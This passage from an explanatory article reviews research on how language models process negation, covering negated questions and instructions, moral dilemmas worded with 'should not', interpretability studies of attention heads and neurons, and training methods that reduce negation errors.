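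The true differences are probably larger. None of the researchers' 11 errors came from overlooking "not". Nine came from a lack of specialist knowledge, which would have hurt them on the affirmative questions too, and two came from badly converted questions. But the researchers had designed the test and knew to look for "not", while other people might take it for a mistake. The models also had to answer immediately with a letter, and the newest date from 2024.

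Later models still have trouble with negated questions about pictures, as Yoon and colleagues found with Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. In *Evaluating and Enhancing Negation Comprehension in Remote Sensing MLLMs* (2026), eight smaller models answered questions about satellite images. Negation lowered their scores by an average of 8.6% on ordinary questions and 21.3% on scene classification.

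## Negated instructions and negated moral questions

Negation also appears in requests and advice. A company may instruct its chatbot "do not mention competitors", and a user may ask whether someone "should not" do something. If the "not" has no effect, the model does what the company prohibited or recommends what it should have advised against.

### "Do not mention sheep"

People often worry that negated instructions backfire, because they put the forbidden word into the text the model is continuing. Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, using 5,000 templated prompts on nine models with downloadable weights. One prompt asks for text about farm animals, adds "Do not mention sheep" and continues with a sentence about cows and pigs.

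The text after the ban served as a distraction and ran to as many as 1,024 tokens. It was either related to the topic, grammatical filler or repetition. The models didn't write anything. The researchers measured how likely the forbidden word was to come next, and compared that with its likelihood after the longest distracting texts:

change in bits = log₂ P(forbidden word | this prompt) − average log₂ P(forbidden word | longest distracting texts)

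An increase of one bit means the word is twice as likely, and three bits mean it is eight times as likely. The table gives the average increase over all lengths of distracting text, counting any decrease as zero.

| Model | Parameters | Related text | Filler | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 124 million | 1.73 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| LFM2 | 350 million | 2.09 | 2.49 | 0.38 |
| Pythia | 410 million | 2.89 | 1.62 | 0.21 |
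| Bloom | 560 million | 4.26 | 0.88 | 4.35 |
| OPT | 2.7 billion | 3.61 | 3.50 | 1.49 |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 2.83 | 2.58 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3 | 14 billion | 2.33 | 3.64 | 2.35 |
| GPT-NeoX | 20 billion | 4.06 | 3.80 | 3.00 |
| GPT-OSS | 20 billion | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.00 |

Mann and colleagues conclude that banning a word makes models more likely to produce it. They also conclude that related text has the strongest effect, and that a few attention heads (parts of the model that pass information between words) cause most of the effect. Related text had the strongest effect in five of the nine models, and GPT-OSS showed almost no effect.

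But both sides of the comparison include the ban, so a positive number means only that "sheep" is more likely soon after the instruction than long after it. Distraction mostly weakened the effect. In every model except GPT-OSS, the effect had fallen to half its peak before the distracting text was a quarter of the way up the range of lengths. Language models tend to reuse words that have just appeared, so "Do mention sheep" might have raised the probability just as much. The researchers also wrote prompts without the ban, but their main results don't use them, and those prompts can't isolate the effect of "not" because they leave out the word "sheep" too.

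*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) describes the failures differently. The study used 2,500 prompts that each forbid one word, such as a request for the capital of France that forbids "Paris". It reports that the ban lowered the word's probability when the model obeyed, and lowered it much less, or not at all, when the model disobeyed. On this evidence, a failed ban is usually too weak rather than counterproductive. Yoon and colleagues gave a similar explanation for models that answer "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?"

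### Forbidden ideas inside a model

A model can avoid a word and still be influenced by the concept it names. For example, a model describing a kitchen without mentioning knives might write a lot about chopping. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) tests for this influence with 17 concepts and 136 writing tasks.

One task was "Describe an arctic environment." The researchers gave it either alone, with a request to include a white bear, or with the instruction "Do not mention white bear." Another version forbade the idea without naming it, by ruling out any large white mammal living in arctic regions. They then trained simple programs to detect each concept from the numbers inside the model. A score near 1 means the program confidently detects the concept.

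| Model | How the prompt referred to the concept | Concept absent | Concept forbidden | Concept requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, last layer | By name | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1, all layers | By description when forbidden | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Mistral, all layers | By description when forbidden | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Gemma, all layers | By description when forbidden | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.71 |

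Forbidding a concept made it much easier to detect than not mentioning it, but generally no easier than requesting it. In a few early layers of Llama, however, forbidden concepts were easier to detect than requested ones. In layer 3, using only the end of the prompt, the forbidden concept scored 0.67 and the requested one 0.37. Ramnauth and Scassellati conclude that they did not find a full white-bear effect, which would require forbidden concepts to be consistently more detectable than requested ones.

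As the researchers suggest, a model needs some record of a forbidden concept, such as white bears, to avoid it. A high score for that concept therefore isn't necessarily a fault.

They report that Llama never used the forbidden words. But they calculated this after excluding every output that broke the ban. Of the 408 outputs written under a direct ban, 375 remained. If all 33 missing outputs named the concept, the model named it about 8% of the time under the ban, compared with 10% when the prompt neither requested nor forbade it. The ban may therefore have changed the model's choice of words very little. When asked to include the concept, Llama did so only 48% of the time.

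The remaining outputs were slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than outputs written without any ban (similarity of 0.285 compared with 0.273). Banning something unrelated, such as flowers, led to a larger increase, so the closeness may not be a trace of the forbidden idea. Part of the difference between the two bans may come from outputs that named the concept, which the researchers removed only when the concept was forbidden.

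### Wegner's white bears

The titles of these studies refer to experiments that the psychologist Daniel Wegner began publishing in 1987. *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts* describes the usual design. Two groups spend several minutes thinking and signal whenever they think of a white bear. For part of that time, one group also tries not to think of one. Afterwards, both groups may think about anything.

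While people are suppressing the thought, they usually report thinking of a white bear less often than the other group, unless they also have a second mental task, such as remembering a number. Once they are free to think about anything, they usually report it more often than the other group, which is called the rebound effect. In a 2020 meta-analysis of such experiments, Deming Wang, Martin Hagger and Nikos Chatzisarantis found this rebound with or without a second task. They found an increase during suppression only when people had a second task.

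*No sound is more distracting than the one you're trying not to hear* summarizes Wegner's theory, which involves two mental processes. One searches for other things to think about. The other checks for the forbidden thought, which keeps it easy to bring to mind. When the search stops, the thought returns. *Taming the white bear* describes Wegner's earlier explanation, that people come to associate the white bear with whatever they used to distract themselves, so those things later remind them of it. The effect of a second task is also disputed. *Reconsidering thought suppression and ironic processing* argues that switching between tasks may disrupt suppression by itself.

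The likeness to language models is limited. Both people and models need some representation of what they are avoiding, but neither model study removed the prohibition and then measured the model's responses, so neither tested for a rebound in Wegner's sense. Mann and colleagues treat distracting text as equivalent to a second task, but their effect shrank as the text grew longer, whereas a second task makes suppression harder for people. Wegner also measured thoughts rather than speech, and someone can think of a white bear without mentioning it.

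### A game of Taboo

The party game Taboo provides a closer comparison, because people and models must obey the same kind of ban. A player describes a word without using any of the five related words on the card, or words closely related to those five. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on 194 Italian cards and eight people on some of those cards.

| Who described the word | Obeyed the ban | Used a forbidden word exactly |
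|---|---|---|
| People, speaking without preparation | 82.1% | 2.6% |
| People, writing carefully | 97.5% | 0% |
| People, ten cards that everyone described | 91.2% | 0% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 91.2% | 2.6% |
| GPT-OSS, without reasoning | 72.2% | 16.0% |
| GPT-OSS, with reasoning | 97.4% | 1.0% |

The ban clearly made the models avoid the forbidden words more often. Without the ban, only 34.0% of Gemma's descriptions happened to avoid them, compared with 24.7% for GPT-OSS without reasoning and 34.0% for GPT-OSS with reasoning. Gemma and GPT-OSS with reasoning obeyed the ban about as well as people. GPT-OSS without reasoning did worse than every group of people, most clearly in how often it used the exact forbidden word.

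The comparison is rough because people and models mostly described different cards, and the models could also lose points for giving away the answer. Candussio and colleagues didn't ask people to describe words without a ban, so we can't tell whether the ban changed people's descriptions more than the models'.

Another approach is to tell the model what to do instead. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) recommends this for models that already have an answer and must write the reasoning that leads to it. It argues that telling the model "do not reveal the answer" keeps it anchored to the answer, and that giving it an outline to follow works better. But an outline also provides extra guidance, so avoiding the word "not" may not be why it works better.

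### "They should not rob the store"

Moral dilemmas have no agreed right answer, but a test can check whether a model's verdict stays the same when the wording changes. *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) tested 23 models on 14 dilemmas, 30 times for each wording. In one, a repairman cannot afford surgery that may save his daughter from permanent disability, and he knows of a business that would be easy to break into.

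The model receives the proposal "They should rob the store to pay for the surgery", or the same sentence with "should not", and replies "agree" or "disagree". To score both wordings on the same scale, Elkins and Chun count agreeing with "should" and disagreeing with "should not" as endorsing the robbery. A model that judges the robbery consistently should therefore get about the same score with both wordings.

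Their follow-up, *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026), audited 16 models on the same dilemmas. This table shows how often each group's replies counted as endorsing the proposed action, averaged over the dilemmas.

| Models | 23 models, "should" | 23 models, "should not" | 16 models, "should" | 16 models, "should not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 29% | 80% | 24% | 77% |
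| US commercial models | 25% | 40% | 25% | 34% |
| Chinese commercial models | 31% | 27% | 37% | 21% |

The two audits are not independent evidence. They cover many of the same models, with nearly identical scores, so they probably share much of their data.

Both audits also used a longer pair of proposals, for example that the repairman should or should not save his daughter if it means robbing the store. Open models disagreed with the negated version almost every time, which counts as endorsing the robbery. But someone could disagree with it only because they want the daughter saved. The overall instability scores combine all four wordings, so they don't measure the effect of "not" alone.

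### Ignoring "not" and agreeing with everything

A model that ignores "not" gives the same reply to "They should rob the store" and "They should not rob the store", but so does a model that agrees with every proposal. The table shows the replies that different tendencies would produce, with the reply to "They should rob the store" first in each cell.

| Habit | If the model opposes robbery | If the model favors robbery |
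|---|---|---|
| Applies "not" correctly | Disagree, agree | Agree, disagree |
| Ignores "not" | Disagree, disagree | Agree, agree |
| Agrees with every proposal | Agree, agree | Agree, agree |
| Disagrees with every proposal | Disagree, disagree | Disagree, disagree |
| Disagrees with any proposal containing "not" | Disagree, disagree | Agree, disagree |

Two "agree" replies count as endorsing the robbery under "should", but under "should not" it takes two "disagree" replies. A model that agreed with everything would therefore score lower under "should not". The open models' score instead rose from 29% under "should" to 80% under "should not". This means they agreed with only 29% of the "should" proposals and 20% of the "should not" ones, so they mostly disagreed with both.

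In the audit of 16 models, the open models agreed with 24% of "should" proposals and 23% of "should not" proposals. Elkins and Chun favor the explanation that these models ignored "not", which fits the overall rates but not the responses to individual dilemmas. For example, the open models agreed 52% of the time that the repairman should rob the store and never agreed that he should not. If they had ignored "not", they would have agreed about half the time in both cases.

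Another dilemma asks whether a soldier should fire on a building that probably shelters both terrorists and civilians. With either wording, 100% of the open models' replies counted as endorsing the shooting. A model that consistently supported firing would give this result, though Elkins and Chun cite it as a case of ignoring "not". A model that ignored the "not" would have agreed both that the soldier should fire and that he should not.

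In both dilemmas, the open models disagreed with every proposal that contained "should not". Similarly, when García-Ferrero and colleagues asked Flan-T5 and Vicuna to judge statements, the models answered "false" to nearly every negated one. The open models here may likewise associate "not" with "disagree", although they agreed with about a fifth of the "should not" proposals overall.

A person who thinks an action is optional could also reasonably disagree with both proposals, because "should" and "should not" are contraries, like "happy" and "unhappy". This probably explains little of the result, because human readers found only one such judgment among 198 of the models' responses.

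### What the models' explanations reveal

Those readers were checking whether "disagree" meant what the scoring assumed. Each model had to give its decision and then a short explanation. Of the 102 sampled responses scored as endorsing the action, 39 did not endorse it. In 25 of these, the explanation opposed the action. A model might, for example, disagree that the repairman should not rob the store and then explain why robbery is wrong.

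Such a model seems to disagree with the robbery rather than with the sentence in the prompt. The contradiction is still a fault, because a program that reads only the decision would record the opposite of what the explanation recommends. Decisions and explanations conflicted in 32% of the open models' responses, compared with 4.5% for US commercial models and 3% for Chinese ones.

On the automatic scale, average endorsement across the 16 models rises from about 28% under "should" to about 42% under "should not". Using the human readings to correct these figures, Elkins and Chun estimate that genuine endorsement falls from 34% to 26%. Their estimates are rough because the sample is small, but they don't support the idea that "should not" makes models favor the action. The larger audit's 80% figure comes from the same automatic scoring and probably overstates endorsement too.

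Models may give more consistent verdicts across different wordings when they reason before deciding. On an instability scale from 0 (the same verdict with every wording) to 1 (a complete reversal), the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 scored 0.23 overall and the non-reasoning version scored 0.48. The difference was smaller for Kimi K2, which scored 0.32 with reasoning and 0.39 without it.

### Answers that change without "not"

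Models can also give contradictory answers to two questions that contain no negation. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, asked ten recent models whether they approved of a course of action and, separately, whether they opposed it. A consistent model that answers "yes" to one question should answer "no" to the other. The experiment used 20 dilemmas and about 1.35 million questions.

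Huang varied the order of the options and sometimes replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. This separated agreement bias in the strict sense, which is the tendency to affirm whatever the question asks, from the tendencies to choose a particular word or the option in a particular position.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest overall bias, −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1. Of this, −0.70 was a preference for the word "no" and −0.21 a preference for the option printed last. It had almost no tendency to affirm (0.04). GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning looked nearly unbiased when Huang compared only its yes/no answers (−0.08), but with neutral labels it had a strong tendency to affirm (0.42), leaning toward approving when asked whether it approved and toward opposing when asked whether it opposed.

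These results suggest another explanation for some of the inconsistency in Elkins and Chun's audits. Their prompt always listed "agree" before "disagree", so a model that prefers the last option would tend to disagree with both proposals, whether or not it processed the "not". Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral answers were also highly sensitive to labels, even to a change as small as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)".

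Reasoning reduced some of these biases. Sonnet 4.5's overall bias shrank by 0.70, and Luna's tendency to affirm fell from 0.42 to 0.22. When models stated a decision in their own words instead of choosing from answer options, two other models that read the statements agreed on the decision 99.3% of the time.

### "Forbid" and "not allow"

People's answers also depend on whether a question asks about allowing something or forbidding it. In a survey experiment that Donald Rugg published in 1941, some Americans were asked whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and others whether it should forbid them. Among people who gave an opinion, 75% said it should not allow the speeches, but only 54% said it should forbid them. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser found the same pattern in surveys in the 1970s. A common explanation is that "forbid" sounds harsher than "not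 allow", so people without a strong view answer "no" to both questions.

On Elkins and Chun's scale, support for permitting the speeches was 25% when the question said "allow" and 46% when it said "forbid", a difference of 21 points. In the audit of 23 models, the difference between "should" and "should not" was 51 points for open models and 15 for US commercial ones. The survey and audit results can't be compared exactly, because the subjects differ and "forbid" is a different verb rather than an added "not". But the survey shows that people's answers can shift by about as much as the commercial models' answers did.

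Some direct evidence suggests that models are less consistent than people on moral questions. Huang cites a 2025 study by Cheung, Maier and Lieder in which models gave the same answer to opposite questions far more often than people did. But that comparison is about yes/no bias and doesn't isolate the effect of "not".

Neither audit by Elkins and Chun gave the dilemmas to people, so the audits can't show whether "should not" affects models more than people. People seem unlikely to show a rise as large as the open models' 51 points, but they may also be confused about what it means to disagree with "They should not rob the store". A fair comparison would give people the same forced choice and then ask them to explain it, so that readers could check their answers for the same kind of contradiction.

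## How models compute "not", and training that reduces the errors

When a model answers "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?", the "not" may have had no effect inside it, or the right effect but too weakly. Researchers can't tell which from the answer alone, but if the model's weights are downloadable, they can read and change every number it computes. Two papers from 2026, one by Zhou and colleagues and one by Yoon and colleagues, use this access to trace negation step by step. Both find that "not" changes the computation even when the answer is wrong, but they explain the errors differently.

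### Heads, layers and switching parts off

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers and updates the lists in a series of steps called layers. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 has 32 layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, so "Spain" can affect the list for the last token in a question. Each head divides its attention among the tokens in shares that add up to 100%. Each layer also contains neurons, which transform each token's list separately. After the final layer, the model turns the last token's list into a score for every possible next token.

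Researchers find out what a part of a model does by switching it off and running the model again. If the model then answers "frog" instead of "dog", that part was helping to produce "dog". They can also use patching, which replaces a part's output with its output for a different prompt, such as the same question without "not". A third method converts a part's output directly into words, as if it came from the final layer, to show which words it makes more or less likely.

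### Late layers that favor the wrong answer

Zhou and colleagues built 648 pairs of prompts from 162 questions, each worded in four ways, and tested six base models of similar size. Sensitivity in this table is the share of pairs in which "not" shifted the model's preference in the right direction. The last column shows accuracy on the negated prompts after the researchers restricted attention in the later layers.

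| Model | Affirmative | Negated | Sensitivity | Negated, attention restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |

The restriction applied to the last token, where the model forms its answer. From a chosen layer onward, that token could draw information only from itself and the first token, which is just a marker for the start of the text. Those two tokens normally receive 64% to 80% of the attention, so the restriction disturbs the model less than it might seem.

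Restricting Llama from layer 17 onward raised its accuracy on negated prompts by 17 points and lowered it only slightly on affirmative ones. The later heads must therefore have been causing errors on the negated prompts. After "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", they apparently respond to "amphibian" by raising the score of "frog", a word that often appears near it, regardless of the "not". Zhou and colleagues call these heads shortcuts.

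The shortcuts explain only part of the problem. Llama's accuracy gap was 45 points, and the restriction closed 17 of them. Across the six models, it closed between about a fifth and two fifths of the gap, even at each model's best starting layer. The requirement for one particular word doesn't explain the rest either. When the researchers averaged the scores of several right answers and several wrong ones, accuracy on negated prompts rose by only 4 to 8 points.

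The bias seems to form early in training. Published copies of OLMo 2 from different stages of training show that its accuracy on negated prompts first fell sharply, then partly recovered and leveled off. The model was already sensitive to negation early on. This resembles the U-shaped trend with model size on NeQA, where models learned the affirmative answer before they learned to reverse it.

### From "not gas" to "solid"

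A model could compute the meaning of "not a gas" in two ways. In suppression, it raises the scores of all plausible answers, including oxygen and iron, then lowers the scores of the gases. In construction, it combines "not" and "gas" into a new concept, such as "solid", which directly raises the score of iron.

Zhou and colleagues found evidence of both in Llama and Mistral. In Llama, the process runs roughly as follows:

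1. In the first few layers, attention heads carry information about "not" to the word it negates. By layer 4, a simple program can tell almost perfectly from that word's numbers whether the prompt was negated.
2. Around layer 14, heads carry the combined meaning to the last token. Converted into words, their output includes "solid" for "not gas", "America" for "not in Asia" and "inland" for "not located near the ocean". Switching off attention around this layer sharply lowers accuracy on negated prompts.
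3. In later layers, neurons turn the combined meaning into possible answers. For "not gas", these include "metal" and "silver".

To measure how common construction is, Zhou and colleagues took the ten words that attention raised most in each of layers 10 to 18 and had another language model look for any related to the negated idea. It found at least one for more than 80% of the prompts. A similar search of the words lowered most found some related to the original idea, such as "Europeans" for "not in Europe", for more than 30% of the prompts. They conclude that construction plays the larger role.

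Because the search covered 90 words for each prompt, some matches could be accidental. But matches were most frequent at layer 14, where switching off attention did the most damage, and accidental matches would not be expected to peak there. The evidence for the third step is weaker, because it comes from about 20 prompts examined by hand, and the relevant features could be interpreted for only eight of them.

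The evidence from GPT-2, an older and much smaller model, is less clear. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) traced negation mainly to attention heads in layers 4 to 6. Switching these heads off moved the paper's measure of negation one way on its own sentences and slightly the other way on a separate collection. The measure is also odd, because it counts a success whenever a word becomes more likely after a negation, when the word should often become less likely.

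### How "Madrid" becomes less likely

Yoon and colleagues studied instruction-tuned models, mostly the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. They began with questions for which the model had successfully changed its answer.

In Gemma, "not" has little direct effect on the last token. It first affects the words that specify the kind of answer, such as "the capital of", mainly in layers 8 to 11. These and other words then affect the last token in layers 22 to 25.

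By that point, "not" changes the last token's numbers in much the same way whatever the question. The change for each question had an average similarity of 0.85 to the average change, where 1 would mean the same direction every time. The change therefore works more like a general instruction to give a different answer, since it can't specify "Paris" or any other answer. Yoon and colleagues call it the negation signal. When they subtracted the average change from the numbers for a negated question, Gemma returned to its original answer in up to 49% of cases.

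The signal was much weaker in two of the other models. This table shows how often each model gave its original answer to a negated question, before and after the researchers subtracted the signal at one fixed layer.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 13.8% | 40.1% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 4.6% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion parameters | 1.1% | 11.6% |
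| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 19.6% | 19.7% |

The fixed layer was not the most effective one for Qwen or Llama, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the evidence for a single shared signal comes mainly from Gemma.

Yoon and colleagues describe three changes that follow the signal:

- Some heads pay less attention to "Spain", which weakens the retrieval of "Madrid".
- Other heads pay more attention to "the capital of", which keeps the answer a city.
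- Certain neurons favor a particular alternative, such as "Paris", and they tend to favor the same one whichever city the question excludes.

The researchers tested these parts by replacing their outputs with the ones they had produced for the affirmative question. Replacing the outputs of five heads moved the model's preference 21% of the way back toward the original answer, compared with 2% for randomly chosen heads. The shift was 25% for 256 neurons, compared with almost nothing for random ones, and 35% for both groups together. No single head accounts for much of the shift. Restoring only what head L31H13 (number 13 in layer 31) draws from words such as "Spain" moved the preference by 0.8%.

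The neurons may suppress the original answer more than they promote an alternative. When the researchers doubled the effect of negation on these neurons, the original answer became thousands of times less likely, and the alternative also became somewhat less likely.

### Successes and failures compared

Attention head L31H13 has little effect on its own, but its attention differs between successes and failures. The table gives the share that went to words such as "Spain".

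| Gemma's answer to the negated question | Affirmative question | Negated question |
|---|---|---|
| Changed | 36.3% | 8.6% |
| Repeated the original | 38.1% | 17.2% |

Attention to "Spain" falls in both cases, so "not" has an effect even when the model answers "Madrid". But about twice as much attention remains in the failures as in the successes. For 150 questions, Gemma changed its answer with one negation cue, such as "not", and repeated it with another, such as "never". The remaining attention on these questions was 8.5% in the successes and 16.2% in the failures, so the difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain the difference.

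Yoon and colleagues tested whether the correction is too weak by strengthening it in 606 of the failures. When they doubled the effect of negation on the 256 neurons, Gemma still repeated its answer in 59% of cases. Removing what five heads drew from words like "Spain" left the figure at 95%, and making both changes reduced it to 58%. A weak correction is therefore part of the cause, but more than half of the errors remained.

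The link with confidence is also only partly explained. Models repeat an answer more often when they were confident in it, but this does not seem to be because the heads supplying "Madrid" do so more strongly in the failures. Yoon and colleagues measured the support these heads gave the original answer in affirmative questions. The support was not stronger in any of the four models for the questions that later failed, and it was weaker in the smaller Gemma.

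### Two explanations of the same error

The two papers agree that "not" first affects other words in the prompt, that middle layers carry the result to the last token, and that the model then makes some answers less likely and others more likely. They disagree about why this fails. According to Zhou and colleagues, the model computes the negation well enough, but a separate shortcut overrides it. Yoon and colleagues attribute the failure to the negation process itself, which can be too weak or can favor the answer it should exclude.

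The two accounts may partly describe the same thing. A late head that still draws on "amphibian" and raises "frog" looks much like a head that still attends to "Spain" and supplies "Madrid". One team calls this a shortcut, while the other calls it an incomplete correction. The two interventions had very different effects, but they also differed in scope, since Zhou and colleagues restricted every head in the later layers and Yoon and colleagues removed the contribution of only five heads.

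One team may emphasize construction and the other suppression because they used different prompts. "Not a gas" leaves two obvious alternatives, liquid and solid, so the model can replace the phrase with a single idea. "Not the capital of Spain" leaves thousands of cities and has no natural opposite. People's eye movements similarly differed depending on whether "not blue" left one other color or several.

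The teams also used different kinds of models. Zhou and colleagues chose base models to avoid the effects of later training, while Yoon and colleagues chose instruction-tuned ones. Testing both sets of prompts on the base and tuned versions of one model would help settle which differences are real.

### Whether people process negation differently

According to Yoon and colleagues, people process negation by first retrieving the original meaning and using it to work out what to exclude, while models only suppress the original answer and promote a favored one. Knowing that Madrid is the capital of Spain should therefore help a person avoid that answer, but it can make a model more likely to repeat it.

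The claim about people in this contrast depends on the two-step account, whose strict version doesn't fit all the evidence. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the two steps "need not be strictly sequential". There is also evidence of suppression in people. Reading "not" seems to draw on the brain system that stops movements, and in an experiment by Zuanazzi and colleagues, "not good" weakened the brain's representation of "good" without reversing it. Zhou and colleagues cite that experiment as evidence that people, like their models, construct negated ideas.

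So the claim that people use the original meaning and models suppress it is too simple. People and models may still differ in a narrower way. Gemma doesn't reliably change its usual alternative when that alternative is the answer to exclude, so it may answer "Paris" even when the question excludes the capital of France. People who know that Paris is the capital would probably avoid this mistake if they took the question literally, but Yoon and colleagues didn't test any people.

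### Training that amplifies the model's own correction

If the correction goes in the right direction but not far enough, training could strengthen it. Yoon and colleagues designed a method called Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT) to do this. Logits are the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before it converts them into probabilities. The method calculates a target score for each token:

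target score = affirmative score + β × (negated score − affirmative score)

The term in brackets is the change that "not" already causes. With β at 1, the target is the model's current score for the negated question, and a larger β makes the change bigger. The method uses the smallest β between 1 and 20 that makes some other token score higher than the original answer by a large enough margin. That margin must be at least the original answer's lead over the second-highest token in the affirmative question. In this example with invented scores, β is 2.25.

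| Answer | Affirmative question | Negated question | Change | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madrid | 10 | 8 | −2 | 5.5 |
| Barcelona | 6 | 6.5 | +0.5 | 7.1 |
| Paris | 5 | 7 | +2 | 9.5 |

Adding "not" narrows Madrid's lead, but Madrid still has the highest score, 8. Madrid led Barcelona by 4 points in the affirmative question, so the target puts Paris 4 points ahead of Madrid in the negated one. If the model had been less sure, scoring Madrid at 7 in the affirmative question and 5 in the negated one, Paris would have won the negated question by 2 points. The method would not change the scores in that case, because 2 points is more than Madrid's 1-point lead over Barcelona in the affirmative question.

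Training then minimizes

loss = distance from the target on negated questions + 4 × change in the answers to affirmative questions

where the second term keeps the model from forgetting what it knew. Nobody has to supply a correct alternative, because the target comes from the model's own scores.

The researchers trained Gemma 3 on 14,951 pairs from PopQA, one of their six question sources. They compared ALiT with three other methods. Ordinary fine-tuning trained the model to give an answer borrowed from another question of the same kind. Unlikelihood training only penalized the original answer. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trained the model to prefer a borrowed answer to the original one. All three also included the term that protects affirmative answers.

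| Training | Changed answer, PopQA | Changed answer, other sources | Right category, other sources | Diversity, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1% | 46.9% | 96.6% | 90.9% |
| ALiT | 96.6% | 85.0% | 97.6% | 86.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 96.8% | 86.5% | 99.1% | 8.0% |
| Unlikelihood | 99.9% | 89.4% | 57.7% | 75.2% |
| DPO | 100% | 99.2% | 52.6% | 73.6% |

All four methods made the model change its answers far more often, so the increase alone doesn't support one explanation of the failures over another. The side effects are better evidence about the causes. After unlikelihood training or DPO, more than 40% of the changed answers on the other sources belonged to the wrong category. After ALiT, the changed answers almost always belonged to the right category, which suggests that the change caused by "not" already pointed toward a suitable answer and mainly needed to be larger.

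Diversity is the share of responses to each type of question that differ from the most common answer. After ordinary fine-tuning it was 8%, so a single answer made up about 92% of the responses to each type. That answer is wrong whenever the question excludes it. On such questions, ordinary fine-tuning reduced the change rate from 34% to 19%.

The training setup may partly explain this collapse. The borrowed answers were random, so the examples didn't indicate which alternative to choose. The model also always gave its most likely answer, so even a slight preference for "Paris" over other cities would produce "Paris" every time.

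ALiT improved the change rate to 40% when the favorite was the original answer and to 67% when it wasn't. These figures are hard to reconcile with its overall rates of 85% and 97%, so the size of the improvement on the hardest questions is uncertain. The comparison also leaves out a version of ALiT that uses the same β for every question, so the results support strengthening the correction more clearly than they support adjusting it to the model's confidence.

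The trained model kept its accuracy on affirmative questions and lost only 0.4 points on average across four general tests. But Yoon and colleagues measured whether its answers to negated questions changed and belonged to the right category, not whether they were correct.

### Penalizing the denied word

Unlikelihood training was an early remedy for BERT's errors. Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding by Understanding Not*, used a program to negate sentences from Wikipedia, and then showed BERT each original followed by its negation with a word hidden. After "Humans have a rational soul", the second sentence was "Humans do not have a rational" and a hidden word. The penalty for predicting "soul" was

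penalty = −log(1 − P(soul))

With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.92 if the model gives "soul" a probability of 60% and 0.01 if the probability is 1%. Without the first sentence for comparison, BERT has no information showing that "soul" is wrong in the second, because most sentences are neither well-known facts nor obvious falsehoods. To keep BERT from giving "soul" a low probability everywhere, the researchers also trained it to leave its predictions for affirmative sentences unchanged.

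On the negated facts that Kassner and Schütze collected, the smaller BERT's average error rate fell from 9% to 4%, and its accuracy on the original facts stayed about the same. Its top prediction for the word after "iOS is not developed by" changed from "Apple" to "Microsoft".

However, the only error on this test is repeating the original answer, so a model that gave random words after every negation would score almost perfectly, as Rezaei and Blanco point out. After training, BERT completed "Charles Nodier did not die in" with "vain" instead of "Paris". "Vain" is grammatical here but isn't a place. Five years later, unlikelihood training often made Gemma give answers of the wrong category too.

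The benefit also varied across tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy on negated items rose from 65% to 74% in the test with the least training data, but by less than 2 points in the two with far more. Hosseini and colleagues suspect that the long training for those two tests made BERT forget what it had learned about negation.

### Predicting whether a negation comes next

In a 2025 study, Rezaei and Blanco trained BERT and RoBERTa to anticipate negation. In one task, the model is given a sentence and predicts whether the next one contains a negation. For example, "The weather report showed sunny skies" is followed by "But it didn't stay that way", so the correct answer is yes. In the other task, the model is given two sentences and predicts whether the second followed the first in the original text. After "The computer screen stayed blank", the true continuation is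 "It didn't display any images", and the false one is "It displayed some images". Both tasks use ordinary text, so nobody has to label the examples.

On CondaQA, the reading test with edited Wikipedia passages, the larger RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 64.9% to 67.3% with the first task, 68.0% with the second and 68.3% with both. People's accuracy is 91.9%, more than 23 points higher than the best of these.

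The second task has a separate score for each version of the passages, which shows whether the training helped with negation in particular.

| Model | Original, negated | Affirmative edit |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, larger | 66.6% → 71.1% | 65.6% → 67.1% |
| RoBERTa, smaller | 50.1% → 57.8% | 44.1% → 59.6% |
| BERT, larger | 49.4% → 53.3% | 47.8% → 52.7% |

The larger RoBERTa gained three times as much on negated passages as on affirmative ones, as expected if it had learned about negation. The smaller one gained twice as much on affirmative passages as on negated ones, so some of the benefit probably came from better reading in general, or from detecting that an edit had changed the passage.

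### Training on prefixes and suffixes

Most of this training used only "not", "n't" and "never". Tan and Blanco repeated the first task with 214 negation cues and compared equally large sets of single-word cues, multi-word cues and affixal cues such as "unable". Affixal cues gave the best results on CondaQA for all four models in their main comparison. The table shows the larger RoBERTa's accuracy.

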